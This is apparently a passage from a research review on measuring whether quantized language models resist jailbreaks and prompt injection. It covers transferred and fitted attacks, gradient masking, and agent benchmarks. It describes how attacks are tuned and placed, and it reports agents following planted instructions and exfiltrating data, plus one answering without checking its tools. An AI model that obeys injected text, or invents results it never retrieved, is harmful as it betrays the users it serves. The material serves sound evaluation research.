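The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0, 84% about 1 and 16% about −1. A higher d′ means better discrimination. The position of the threshold is

c = −½ × [z(share of harmful requests refused) + z(share of harmless requests refused)]

and a lower c means a more cautious model.

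Kaya did not calculate either number. The last three rows of the table below are rough calculations from Kaya's published rates, with every jailbreak that a model did not fulfil counted as a refusal.

| Llama-3.2-3B | Original | Four-bit copy | MXFP4 copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks not fulfilled | 55.0% | 65.2% | 71.0% |
| Harmless jailbreak-style requests refused | 9.5% | 15.2% | 14.3% |
| Difference between the two rates | 45.5 points | 50.0 points | 56.7 points |
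| d′ | 1.44 | 1.42 | 1.62 |
| c | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.26 |

The default four-bit copy became more cautious, but its discrimination did not measurably improve. The change in d′, which measures discrimination, has a margin of error of about ±0.24, so discrimination could have improved or declined slightly. The change in c, which measures caution, is more than twice its margin of error.

A lower threshold can by itself produce the 4.5-point rise in the simple difference between the two rates, even if the model gets no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. If d′ stays at 1.43 while c falls from 0.59 to 0.32, the difference rises from about 45 points to about 50. The original model's threshold lay near the middle of the harmful curve, where requests are densest, but towards the thin edge of the harmless one, so lowering it caught more additional harmful requests than harmless ones.

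Calculating d′ assumes two bell curves of equal width, and nobody has checked that for these prompts. Comparing the odds of refusal avoids that assumption. The original model's odds of refusing were 11.6 times as high for a jailbreak as for a harmless request in the same style. The four-bit copy's odds were 10.5 times as high, so this measure shows no gain either.

The MXFP4 copy is more likely to have improved at distinguishing harmful from harmless requests. Its d′ was 0.18 higher than the original's, and it refused slightly fewer harmless requests and fulfilled fewer jailbreaks than the default four-bit copy. The gain is probably within the margin of error, and confirming it would require a larger set of harmless requests.

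All these figures depend on different scoring rules for jailbreaks and harmless requests. On the jailbreaks, a partly compliant reply counts as fulfilment and an incoherent one as a refusal. On the harmless requests, a partial refusal counts as a refusal. If incoherent replies made up two percentage points of the four-bit copy's 65.2% refusal rate on jailbreaks, no longer counting them as refusals would lower its d′ from 1.42 to about 1.37. The changes between copies are more trustworthy than the individual values, because Kaya applied the same rules to every copy.

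Whether the extra caution is worthwhile depends on what share of the requests are harmful. Suppose a model receives 1,000 requests written like jailbreaks, half of them harmful. At Kaya's rates, the four-bit copy would withhold help from about 51 more harmful requests than the original and refuse about 29 more harmless ones. If only ten of the 1,000 were harmful, it would withhold help from about one more harmful request and refuse about 56 more harmless ones.

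### How easily caution shifts

A developer could probably get the same caution by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's request, instead of quantizing the model. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested 13 models with different system prompts. The average c was 0.30 with prompts that emphasised refusing and 0.55 with prompts that emphasised answering. This 0.25 difference is about as large as the shift in the four-bit Llama, although the two were measured on different test prompts. The system prompts had much smaller and less consistent effects on d′.

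An irrelevant change to the input can also shift how readily a model refuses. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached a plain white picture to harmful and harmless requests. The picture clearly moved the refusal threshold in 17 of 22 model settings, making ten stricter and seven looser. In all 14 settings where it clearly affected both kinds of request, refusals of both rose or fell together.

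The results for Qwen3-VL-2B show that a test with only harmful requests can be misleading. With the blank picture, the share of harmful requests the model did not refuse fell from 9.9% to 3.2%, but the share of harmless requests it refused rose from 40.0% to 74.1%. By the formula above, its d′ fell from 1.54 to 1.21, so it had become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

Zhang and colleagues also used a check that doesn't assume bell curves. For each set of requests, they count how many a model newly refuses and how many it newly answers, add 0.5 to each count to avoid dividing by zero, and take the logarithm of the ratio of new refusals to new answers. For Kaya's four-bit Llama, this gives ln(54.5/13.5) = 1.40 on the jailbreaks and ln(17.5/5.5) = 1.16 on the harmless requests. Both are clearly above zero, as expected from a lower threshold.

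Quantization can change how often a model refuses safe questions while hardly changing how often it refuses harmful ones. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tested eight models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. At four bits, Qwen2.5-0.5B refused 22.4 percentage points more of XSTest's safe questions and Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 15.2 points fewer, while refusals of harmful requests hardly changed in either model. Attack success rates would not have shown these changes in safe-question refusals. Kadadekar's over-refusal category would also have missed the increase in Qwen2.5-0.5B, unless ordinary quality had fallen by at least five points too.

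The most promising result in that study came from SmolLM2-1.7B at eight bits. Its refusal rate on harmful requests rose by 12.3 points, while no eight-bit copy's refusal rate on safe questions changed by more than 3.6 points. The model may have gained better judgment, or it may have just become quicker to refuse, which the safe questions might not have revealed because they weren't written to resemble the harmful requests. Rounding the same model to four bits instead lowered its refusal rate on harmful requests by 18.5 points. Across all eight models, Abbas and colleagues estimated that four-bit rounding raised harmful compliance by 2.6 points.

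A model can also refuse more requests at three bits but fewer at two, at least when the rounding affects the attention cache. Xu and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 65.3% of 320 harmful requests with a full-precision cache, 76.6% with a three-bit cache and 34.7% with a two-bit cache. With the three-bit cache, the model refused about 61 requests that it had not refused at full precision, but complied with about 25 that it had refused. A tester who stopped at three bits would have reported a safer model and missed the severe drop in refusals at two bits.

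### Claims that quantized models are more robust

Some researchers report that quantization makes models more robust in general. In *Smaller = Weaker?*, Fang, Ding and colleagues (2025) studied 12 code-writing models with 350 million to 33 billion parameters, at full precision, eight bits and four bits. They altered programming tasks by capitalising up to five random letters, replacing words with synonyms, or translating the text into German and back, and checked how often the resulting programs passed their tests.

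The quantized models came out ahead in 65 of the 126 comparisons (51.59%) and the originals in 54 (42.86%), with seven ties. If the 119 comparisons without ties were coin tosses, a split at least this uneven would happen about a third of the time. The paper's conclusion gives the quantized models' share as 59.72%, which doesn't match the results section.

Fang and colleagues measured robustness with a ratio of two drops in the pass rate:

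RRS = (original's pass rate on clean tasks − on altered tasks) / (quantized copy's pass rate on clean tasks − on altered tasks)

A value above 1 means the quantized copy lost fewer points than the original. The ratio compares raw points, so it doesn't allow for differences in starting performance, although they say it does. Suppose the original falls from 50% to 40% and a weaker copy falls from 30% to 22%. The ratio is 10/8, or 1.25, which favours the copy even though it lost 27% of its successes and the original lost 20%.

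Real results show the same problem. *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (Ayadi, Daróczi and colleagues, 2026) tested how typos and similar changes affect answers to trivia questions. The figures below are for two full-precision models at the milder of two levels of change.

| Model | Clean questions | Altered questions | Points lost | Share of correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
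| Llama-3.2-1B | 33.8% | 19.2% | 14.6 | 43% |
| Llama-3-8B | 69.1% | 51.9% | 17.2 | 25% |

The small model looks more robust when the drop is measured in points, mainly because it had fewer correct answers to lose. This bias probably had little effect on most of Fang and colleagues' comparisons, since quantization lowered performance on clean tasks by only 0.36% at eight bits and 1.19% at four. It would matter far more at two bits, because a collapsed model that solves no tasks would show a drop of zero.

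Fang and colleagues also added random noise to the models' weights, and the quantized models generally withstood large amounts of it better than the originals. This may be because the noise missed most of the quantized models' weights while reaching all of the originals'. The researchers added noise only to parameters that carry gradients, and the library they used, bitsandbytes, normally stores rounded weights without gradients.

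Ayadi and colleagues tested lower precisions, using Llama models of 1 to 70 billion parameters at two, three, four and eight bits. They altered the questions in 15 ways, including typos, emoji, slang and number-for-letter spellings, and concluded that quantization makes models more robust to such changes. But at four bits, accuracy on altered questions only stayed close to the original model's, while the match between confidence and correctness improved. They scored this match as the chance that a model is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one.

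That score can rise while a model gets worse. When Ayadi and colleagues altered the questions heavily, the full-precision Llama-3-70B's accuracy fell from 72.8% to 50.3%, but its confidence score rose from 0.503, about chance, to 0.595. Their recommendation of four bits also comes from comparing models that take up the same amount of memory, not from comparing one model before and after rounding. A four-bit model can have four times as many parameters as a 16-bit model of the same size. They found consistently poor performance at two bits, though extra training after rounding reduced the losses.

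Neither study tested the model against someone trying to defeat it. Ayadi and colleagues call their changes non-adversarial, and Fang and colleagues call theirs attacks but chose them at random. Random typos show how well a model handles typical messy input. An attacker keeps searching for an unusual input that works, and a model that does well on average can still fail badly on that input.

Robustness to typos can conflict with robustness to jailbreaks. Some jailbreaks disguise a harmful request with odd spelling, and a model that can still understand and answer misspelled questions may be more useful to the attacker. A model badly damaged by quantization may fail to understand the disguised request, which would lower both attack success and the model's score on the typo test.

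## Attacks prepared on the full-precision model

An attacker can keep adjusting a jailbreak until it works on one model. Rounding that model's weights moves the boundary between the requests it answers and those it refuses, so a prompt that barely worked on the original may fail on the quantized copy. If testers reuse such prompts on the copy, the attack success rate can fall even though the copy is no harder to attack than the original.

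### Fixed, transferred and fitted attacks

What a comparison between a model and its copy can show depends on how the testers chose their prompts:

- A fixed prompt set is the same for both models, and nobody has tuned it on either of them.
- In a transferred attack, the testers tune prompts on the original and reuse them on the copy.
- In a fitted attack, the testers tune prompts on the copy itself.

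Fixed prompts test both models in the same way, so Kaya could use them to measure a shift in refusal. But one model can still do better on an individual prompt by chance. Fang and colleagues began their study of code-writing models after noticing such a case. Translating a task into German and back changed "given" to "specified", and the full-precision DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B then wrote the wrong program while its quantized copy still wrote a correct one. A different change of wording might have made the copy fail instead.

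Transferred attacks sometimes work on very different models. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) describes a jailbreak prepared on a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 that also worked on OPT-125m, a model about 560 times smaller. OPT-125m was an easy target, though, because it has no safety training.

Transferred attacks also bias the comparison against the original, because the attacker keeps the prompts that happened to work on it. Suppose each new prompt has a 10% chance of working on the original and the same chance of working on the quantized copy, with all outcomes independent. With 25 attempts per request, the attacker finds a working prompt for the original 93% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁵). If the attacker then tries only the saved prompt for each request on the copy, the copy's ASR is about 10%. A new search on the copy, with 25 attempts per request, would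 bring the rate back to 93%.

A real quantized copy resembles its original, so a prompt that works on one is more likely to work on the other than in this example, and the fall should be much smaller. But if a model's replies vary from run to run, some of the fall would appear even if testers reran the saved prompts on the original.

### Transferred and direct attacks on Vicuna-13B

Belkhiter, Zizzo and Maffeis (2024), in *HarmLevelBench*, used 56 questions to test both transferred and fitted attacks on Vicuna-13B, a 2023 chat model with 13 billion parameters. They quantized the model with AWQ and GPTQ, most likely to four bits. PAIR, AutoDAN and GCG are automated methods that tune prompts on a target model. The table shows attack success rates as judged by people.

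| Method | Original | AWQ copy, transferred | AWQ copy, fitted | GPTQ copy, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 94.6% | 66.1% | 85.7% | 64.3% |
| AutoDAN | 100% | 71.4% | 92.9% | 67.9% |
| GCG | 92.9% | 42.9% | 66.1% | 48.2% |

The PAIR prompts lost 28.5 points when transferred to the AWQ copy. That fall has two parts:

original − transferred = (fitted − transferred) + (original − fitted)

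28.5 = 19.6 + 8.9

Running each attack directly on the quantized copy removed about two-thirds of the fall in attack success for PAIR, three-quarters for AutoDAN, and slightly less than half for GCG.

The remaining difference was five questions out of 56 for PAIR and four for AutoDAN, and either could be chance. GCG's remaining gap of 15 questions is probably too large to be chance. The AWQ copy may have been harder to attack in this way. But GCG is the only one of the three that relies on gradients, and its search may have worked less well on the quantized copy.

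The AWQ copy didn't seem more likely to refuse in general. When the researchers asked the questions plainly, people counted 44.6% of its replies as successes, compared with 33.9% of the original's. The difference is six questions and could be chance. The transferred GCG prompts succeeded 42.9% of the time on the copy, no better than the plain questions.

The three judging methods didn't always agree. Scored by a phrase list, the fitted PAIR attack succeeded more often on the AWQ copy (98.2%) than on the original (92.9%). Full compliance, scored by a GPT judge, was also higher on the copy (67.9%, against 60.7%). By either measure, attacking the copy directly removed the whole fall in success. For GCG, the GPT judge's rates of full compliance were 41.1% on the original, 62.5% with transferred prompts and 26.8% with the fitted attack. The 62.5% is hard to reconcile with the human judges' figure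 of 42.9%, so the GCG results are less trustworthy.

The study has other weaknesses. PAIR could make up to 25 attempts per question, which gave the saved prompts an advantage on the original model, and Belkhiter and colleagues don't report rerunning the prompts on that model to measure the advantage. Half of the 56 questions fall in harm levels that they describe as legal and ethical. One asks how to take a shot of espresso at home, so a "successful attack" didn't always produce harmful help.

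Belkhiter and colleagues conclude that quantization generally improves robustness to transferred attacks. But their direct attacks on the AWQ copy show that most of its apparent improvement against PAIR and AutoDAN came from using prompts tuned on another model. They did not attack the GPTQ copy directly, so the drops of about 30 points in PAIR and AutoDAN's success against it could have the same cause.

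### Later results on other models

Later studies cover parts of this comparison. *MixAT* (2025), a study of training models to resist jailbreaks, attacked Zephyr-7B both at full precision and rounded to four bits, apparently with new attacks for each version.

| Zephyr-7B | Full precision | Four bits |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 77.5% | 85.0% |
| PAIR | 100% | 97.5% |
| AutoDAN | 95.0% | 90.0% |
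| GCG | 90.0% | 85.0% |

Each rate comes from 40 requests, so five points is a difference of two requests. When the researchers repeated the attacks on the four-bit version, GCG's success rate varied from 85% to 95%, a wider spread than the gap between the two precisions. Rounding made no clear difference to how often these fitted attacks succeeded. However, Zephyr-7B's defences were so weak that attack success had little room to rise.

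The same study also quantized two versions of Zephyr-7B that had extra training against jailbreaks. For one version, at least one attack worked on 22.5% of requests at full precision and 15.0% at four bits. For the other, the rates were 90.0% and 87.5%. These falls amount to three requests and one request out of 40, so either could be chance. Results for the second kind of training also varied widely between runs. In three runs against a version trained that way, PAIR succeeded 42.5%, 17.5% and 5.0% of the time.

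*MixAT* also shows that transferred attacks can do worse than plain requests, even on a model with almost no protection. On the ordinary four-bit Zephyr-7B, plain requests worked 85.0% of the time, PAIR prompts tuned on that model worked 97.5% of the time, and PAIR prompts tuned on the two hardened versions worked 62.5% and 60.0% of the time. The hardened versions differed from the ordinary model in training rather than precision, so the size of this gap doesn't predict the effect of rounding. But a tester who saw only the transferred results would have thought the model much safer than it was.

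*On Jailbreaking Quantized Language Models Through Fault Injection Attacks* (2025) tested three newer models, Llama-3.2-3B, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3-8B, with jailbreaks that alter a model's weights instead of its prompt. Jailbreaks prepared at full precision often survived rounding to eight bits, but survived rounding to four bits much less often. Coarser rounding changes the weights more, so transferred prompts may also work less well at two or three bits, but none of these studies compared them with prompts fitted to the quantized model at those bit widths.

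Some inputs affect a quantized copy more than its original. Agnihotri and colleagues found such inputs at four bits, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found them at eight bits in *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models*.

### Hidden gradients in image classifiers

Researchers studying image classifiers had already mistaken failed attacks for robustness. In *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks*, Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2017) reported that networks with weights and activations limited to −1 or 1 resisted some attacks better than full-precision networks. They knew that low precision could hide the gradients an attacker uses, and tried to rule this out with additional tests.

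Other defences had the same problem. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven depended on attackers not having useful gradients. Adapted attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly. One of the six, thermometer encoding, coarsely rounded the input by replacing each pixel's exact brightness with one of a few levels. Its developers had measured 50% accuracy under attack, but an adapted attack that could change the images by the same amount reduced accuracy to 0%.

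In *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019) tested whether quantization had this effect. They trained networks at one to four bits, rounding either the weights alone or both the weights and the activations. The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 images (small photographs in ten categories) that each network still classified correctly, so a higher figure means a less successful attack. Unlike SPSA, BIM uses gradients. For the transferred attacks, they prepared the images on the full-precision network.

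| Network | No attack | BIM, direct | SPSA, direct | BIM, transferred | SPSA, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 89% | 7% | 0% | – | – |
| 1-bit weights and activations | 79% | 66% | 16% | 64% | 64% |
| 1-bit weights only | 88% | 7% | 0% | 28% | 29% |
| 2-bit weights only | 88% | 8% | 0% | 33% | 37% |
| 3-bit weights only | 88% | 6% | 0% | 29% | 22% |

The network with one-bit weights and activations looked highly robust against BIM because it kept 66% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 16% under SPSA, a gradient-free attack, and to 11% under another attack that approximated the missing gradients. Gradient-free attacks normally do worse than those that use gradients, so SPSA's greater success was a sign that BIM had failed for lack of useful gradients. Athalye and colleagues had listed this pattern among their warning signs, along with cases where an attacker without access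 to the network does better than one with full access.

On networks with only the weights rounded, direct attacks worked about as well as on the full-precision network, but transferred attacks were much less effective. For example, the network with two-bit weights correctly classified 33% of the transferred BIM images, but only 8% of the images BIM made by attacking it directly. So transferred attacks can fail even when the target's gradients are fully usable.

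Bernhard and colleagues found that the gradients of networks at different precisions pointed in almost unrelated directions, so a change that fooled one network often had little effect on another. But they had trained each network separately, whereas a language model and its quantized copy come from the same training and should have more in common.

### Where the parallel breaks down

Most of the language-model copies in these experiments have rounded weights but ordinary activations, which leaves their response to the input largely smooth. Take one layer that multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W, and let Q stand for rounding:

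weights rounded: output = Q(W)x, and the gradient with respect to x is Q(W)

activations rounded: output = W·Q(x), and the gradient with respect to x is zero almost everywhere

When only the weights are rounded, they stay fixed while the attacker changes the input. A small change in the input still produces a proportional change in the output, so the gradient contains useful information. Gradients vanish only when activations are rounded too, because the output then changes in steps and is flat between them. Methods such as SmoothQuant, which round both weights and activations, could therefore hide gradients in a way that weight-only methods such as AWQ and GPTQ don't.

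Hidden gradients also can't explain why the PAIR prompts transferred poorly to Vicuna-13B's copies, since PAIR works from the model's replies, not its gradients. The software running a model can hinder attacks that do use gradients, even when the model itself doesn't. For example, the software that ran Agnihotri and colleagues' four-bit Qwen3-4B couldn't compute gradients.

A model can respond smoothly and still have gradients that are little use to an attacker. In *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, Gupta and Ajanthan (2020) studied image classifiers with one-bit weights and full-precision activations. Under a standard gradient attack, two such networks kept 18% and 38% accuracy, while their full-precision counterparts fell to 0%. The one-bit networks' gradients were too small to guide the attack, partly because the networks were very confident in their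 answers. When the researchers corrected for this without changing the networks' predictions, the attack almost always succeeded. A two-bit language model could have the same problem even if its activations are at full precision.

### What a transferred attack can support

The transferred PAIR prompts worked for 53 of the 56 questions on the original Vicuna-13B and 37 on its AWQ copy. When Belkhiter and colleagues tuned new prompts on the copy, the number rose to 48. An attacker can do the same if they can download the copy or send it questions. A developer can use the transfer result to estimate how well old jailbreaks will work on a new copy, but a copy that resists them could still be easy to jailbreak with new prompts.

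## Prompt injection against weakened models

A model always reads a jailbreak, because the attacker puts it in the prompt. A prompt injection sits in a web page, file or email, and its usual target is an agent, a model that works through a task by calling tools such as a file reader or an email program. An agent damaged by quantization may stop before it opens the file, or it may open the file and try to follow the injected instructions but get the command wrong. Both failures lower the ASR even though the agent hasn't resisted the attack.

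### What an injection needs from the agent

The attack works only if the agent keeps going until it reads the planted text, understands it, gives it priority over the user's task, and produces a valid action. The action can be exacting, because a call to an email tool needs the right tool name, the right format and the attacker's exact address. Let each rate be the share of runs that get through a stage, out of those that got through the stages before it. Then

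ASR = reach × understand × defer × act

Resistance means a lower rate of deferring to the planted text. Damage from rounding can lower the other three rates, which measure abilities the agent also needs for the user's task. The figures below are invented.

| Stage | Full precision | Two-bit copy |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the planted text | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Understands it | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Puts it ahead of the user's task | 0.50 | 0.70 |
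| Produces a valid action | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| ASR | 43% | 12% |

The attack success rate falls by almost three-quarters, even though the two-bit copy defers to injected text more often than the original does. If a better quantization method brought the other three rates back to 0.95 and left deference at 0.70, attacks would succeed 60% of the time. An attacker might also regain some of the lost success without changing the model, by planting the text where the agent looks first and asking for a simpler action.

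A model with computation collapse would probably fail at every stage. In a model that still works, compounding errors would mostly protect against injected text that the model reaches only after many tool calls.

### Success over valid outputs

Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *InjecAgent*, an early benchmark of injections against agents, tested 30 agents on 1,054 cases. In one, a user asks for reviews of a dentist, and a review turns out to be an order to book an appointment. Most of the agents had to write their reasoning, the name of a tool and its input in a fixed format. An output was invalid if it broke the format, repeated the user's tool call or contained nothing of substance. Zhan and colleagues calculated two success rates:

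ASR-all = successful attacks / all cases

ASR-valid = successful attacks / valid outputs

| Agent | Valid outputs, no attack | Valid outputs, under attack | ASR-all | ASR-valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100.0% | 98.8% | 23.3% | 23.6% |
| Qwen-7B | 82.4% | 24.1% | 21.1% | 87.4% |
| Qwen-4B | 76.5% | 13.7% | 2.0% | 14.6% |
| Llama2-7B | 94.1% | 42.8% | 1.4% | 3.3% |
| Llama2-13B | 100.0% | 1.7% | 0.9% | 50.0% |

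When Qwen-7B produced a valid output under attack, it nearly always did what the attacker wanted. But three-quarters of its outputs under attack were invalid, so it looks slightly safer than GPT-4 when all cases are counted.

Attacks that steal data require the model to fetch the data and then send it to the attacker. A weak model can follow the first instruction more often than a strong one and still complete fewer thefts. Qwen-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters, fetched the user's private data in 53.8% of its valid outputs, compared with 32.7% for GPT-4. It then sent the data to the attacker only 31.2% of the time, compared with 97.7% for GPT-4. The whole theft succeeded in 12.3% of Qwen-0.5B's valid runs and 31.9% of GPT-4's. Some of Qwen-0.5B's failures to send the data may have been refusals, but they were more likely errors in producing the email, since the model had just followed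 the attacker's instruction to fetch the data.

Llama2-7B had a low rate by both measures, which is better evidence of resistance. Even so, some attacks on it failed without a sensible refusal. When an attack failed, GPT-4 graded the relevance of the agent's reply from 0 to 2. Most agents averaged more than 1.7, but Llama2-7B averaged 1.40, Qwen-1.8B 1.38 and Qwen-0.5B 1.13. Zhan and colleagues concluded that less capable models were more likely to give irrelevant replies.

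ASR-valid can also be misleading. Llama2-13B's 50% rests on about 18 valid outputs out of 1,054. The model always produced valid output without an attack, so a general inability to follow the format can't explain why it almost never did under attack. A refusal in ordinary prose would break the format, so excluding invalid outputs may exclude real resistance. The two rates are most useful when reported together, along with the share of valid outputs and a sample of the discarded ones.

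### Agents that never reach the planted text

Every test in *InjecAgent* began after the agent had made the user's tool call and received the planted text. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, Rashidi (2026) tested an agent that had to reach the planted text through its own tool calls. GPT-4o-mini worked through 20 office tasks, such as summarising a financial report, with the attacker's text in the output of one of the first five tools. The table gives the number of runs with each outcome, and the last column is calculated from those counts.

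| Position of the text | Followed | Reached, not followed | Never reached | ASR | ASR among runs that reached it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st tool | 12 | 6 | 2 | 60% | 67% |
| 2nd tool | 4 | 3 | 13 | 20% | 57% |
| 3rd tool | 2 | 5 | 13 | 10% | 29% |
| 4th tool | 0 | 4 | 16 | 0% | 0% |
| 5th tool | 0 | 1 | 19 | 0% | 0% |

Moving the text from the first tool to the second cut the ASR by two-thirds, mostly because the agent read the text in only seven runs instead of 18. Once it had read the text, it was almost as likely to obey. The ASR was zero for the fourth and fifth tools mostly because no task needed more than three tools. It is hard to tell from so few runs whether the agent also became more resistant to text in later tools.

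GPT-4o-mini usually missed the injected text because it had already finished the user's task. A model quantized to two bits might miss it because it had got stuck, and the attack success rate would be the same.

Rashidi's method for separating the outcomes would need changes for a damaged model. It labels a run as resistance if the agent made enough tool calls to reach the planted text but the attacker's target, such as an email address, never appeared in an action. A damaged model that misunderstood the text or misspelt the address would get the same label. Because the method counts tool calls without checking that the text reached the model, a model that called the first tool five times in a row would also count as having resisted text in the third tool's output.

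Claude Haiku 4.5 had an ASR of 0% at every position, for two reasons. When the injected text was in the first tool's output, the model called at least one tool in 11 runs and didn't follow the injection. In the other nine runs, it called no tools. In one of those nine, it was asked about the week's meetings and described a schedule without opening the calendar. The injection failed in that run, but the user presumably didn't get the real schedule.

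### Whether abler models are easier to inject

If weak agents resist injection because they fail to reach, understand or act on the planted instructions, more capable models could be easier to inject. Yi, Kiciman and colleagues (2025) found some support for this in *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models*, first posted in 2023. They gave 25 models emails, web pages, tables, news articles and programming questions containing malicious instructions. These instructions were already in the prompt, so every model reached them.

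On the text tasks, models with higher ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, tended to have higher ASRs (correlation 0.66). GPT-4, the top-rated model, had an overall ASR of 31.0%, compared with an average of 11.8%. On questions about web pages, GPT-4 had an ASR of 27.9%, and ChatGLM-6B, one of the lowest-rated models, had an ASR of 0.6%. Yi and colleagues suggest that more capable models are better at following instructions, including an attacker's.

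The pattern had large exceptions. WizardLM-70B had the third-highest rating but an ASR of 8.0%. The programming questions showed almost no correlation (−0.03), and a 12-billion-parameter model near the bottom of the ratings had the highest ASR, 51.5%.

*MCP-SafetyBench* (Zong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) also found that more capable agents were more vulnerable. It tested 13 models on tasks that used real tool servers, and recorded for every run whether the user's task and the attack succeeded. Models that completed more tasks tended to resist fewer attacks (a correlation of −0.57). OpenAI's o4-mini completed the most tasks, 21.2%, and had the highest ASR, 48.2%. Zong and colleagues think that training a model to carry out tool calls precisely may make it carry out malicious ones too, but they didn't test this. Many of their attacks tampered with the tools rather than planting text in a document.

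Two larger tests in 2026 found no simple relation between capability and attack success. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models as agents that type commands into a computer, using 40 tasks and 56 attacks, with 26,220 attacked runs without defences. The ASR was only weakly correlated with scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning (−0.28). Llama-3.2-3B was among the least capable models tested but had the third-highest ASR, 29.9%, so low capability doesn't guarantee protection.

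Models that took more steps on the tasks when not under attack tended to have higher attack success rates (a correlation of about 0.50). But among runs of the same model, longer ones were no more likely to end in a successful attack, so the correlation may come from other differences between the models rather than from longer runs giving an agent more chances to encounter planted text.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. ASRs ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The correlation between ASR and scores on a hard science test was −0.31, which could easily be chance. Kimi K2's science score was similar to Gemini 2.5 Pro's, but its ASR was 4.8%. Dziemian and colleagues think a model's family and training affect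 its vulnerability more than its ability does.

These results are easier to reconcile if ability matters more at some stages of model development than at others. Many of the models available in 2023 probably couldn't carry out a planted instruction even when they took it for a legitimate one, so more ability meant more successful attacks. Leading models in 2026 can nearly always understand and carry out such an instruction, so the main difference between them is how they were trained to decide whose instructions to follow.

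In most of the competition's scenarios, an attack also counted only if the agent's final reply hid it from the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply met the remaining criteria in about 53% of those cases. A damaged copy might take the harmful action and then ramble about it in its reply, in which case the attack would count as failed.

None of these studies compared a model with its own quantized copy. Different models differ in training as well as ability, whereas rounding changes a model without retraining it. Yi and colleagues argue that injections succeed partly because models have trouble telling information from instructions. Rounding could make that harder, and so could even make the copy more likely to follow injected instructions.

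### Evidence on quantized agents

Several literature searches found no test of prompt injection on an agent with weights at three bits or fewer, though one may exist. The open models in *INFUSE* all ran at 16 bits. *Small Models, Big Tasks* (2025), a study of how well small models write tool calls, mainly covers attacks on the user's own prompt, not instructions planted in outside data.

The closest evidence concerns ordinary agent work at four bits. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) cites an evaluation by Dong and colleagues in which four-bit models lost only 1% to 3% on workflow planning and tool use, but 10% to 15% on real-world applications. The paper also notes that such averages don't show how the damage affects an agent when each step depends on the state left by the previous one.

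If injections follow the same pattern, a four-bit agent might still make valid tool calls but less often reach text deep in a long task. At two bits, many models would fail at the tool calls too. Both are guesses, and neither addresses whether the model defers to injected instructions, which is the only stage that would show resistance. There is no direct evidence yet that extreme quantization makes agents more or less resistant to injection.

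### The user's task beside the attack

The share of user tasks an agent completes, with and without an attack, helps distinguish an agent that ignores injections from one that does nothing. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues reported both completion rates, along with two versions of the attack success rate (ASR). For the first, a judge model classified each run as a successful attack if the planted text had influenced the agent's actions. The second used an automatic check for concrete signs of success, such as a stolen file or a changed password.

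| Model | ASR, judge | ASR, automatic check | User's task completed, no attack | User's task completed, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 29.9% | 16.2% | 17.5% | 13.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.4% | 6.9% | 65.0% | 49.8% |
| GPT-5 | 26.3% | 25.8% | 92.5% | 94.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.2% | 11.4% | 62.5% | 42.5% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest ASR of the 19 models by the judge's count, at 3.2%. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness, because it came from runs cut off by a cost limit. That reading is also doubtful because the automatic check found more than three times as many successful attacks as the judge did, and the agent completed far fewer tasks under attack. A two-bit agent that repeated one command until it hit its step limit could produce the same low ASR.

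Adding the ASR to the task completion rate also shows the minimum share of runs in which both the attacker and the user, or neither, got what they wanted. For Llama-3.2-3B, the sum is 43.7%, so neither did in at least 56.3% of attacked runs. For GPT-5, the sum is 120.6%, so both did in at least 20.6% of runs. GPT-5 often treated the planted instructions as a legitimate part of the job and carried them out alongside the user's task. Task completion therefore can't replace the ASR either, because an agent can finish the user's task and still follow the injection.

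The gap between the two ASRs is a rough estimate of how often an agent tries to carry out the attacker's order but fails. It was 13.7 points for Llama-3.2-3B, the largest of any model, and half a point for GPT-5. The estimate is rough because both measures have errors. In a human-labelled sample, the judge missed 24 of the 60 runs in which the agent had complied with the attacker. The automatic check sometimes flagged a command that the agent would have run anyway.

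Refusal counts are informative for jailbreaks but much less so for prompt injection. No model refused in more than 1.0% of attacked runs. In an earlier set of 100 refusals, the user's task failed in 98. Some agents stopped because they had recognised an attack, but others stopped because they lacked a tool, hit a genuine software error or believed a fake business rule planted by the attacker, who may have wanted the work to stop.

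Task completion without an attack shows how much ability a quantized model has lost, and completion under attack shows whether it can ignore the injected text and finish the task. If a two-bit agent's ASR falls from 43% to 12% while its completion rate without attacks falls from 80% to 20%, lost ability could account for the whole drop in ASR. If completion stays near 80% both with and without the attack, the agent can still do its job, and resistance to the attack is the more likely explanation.

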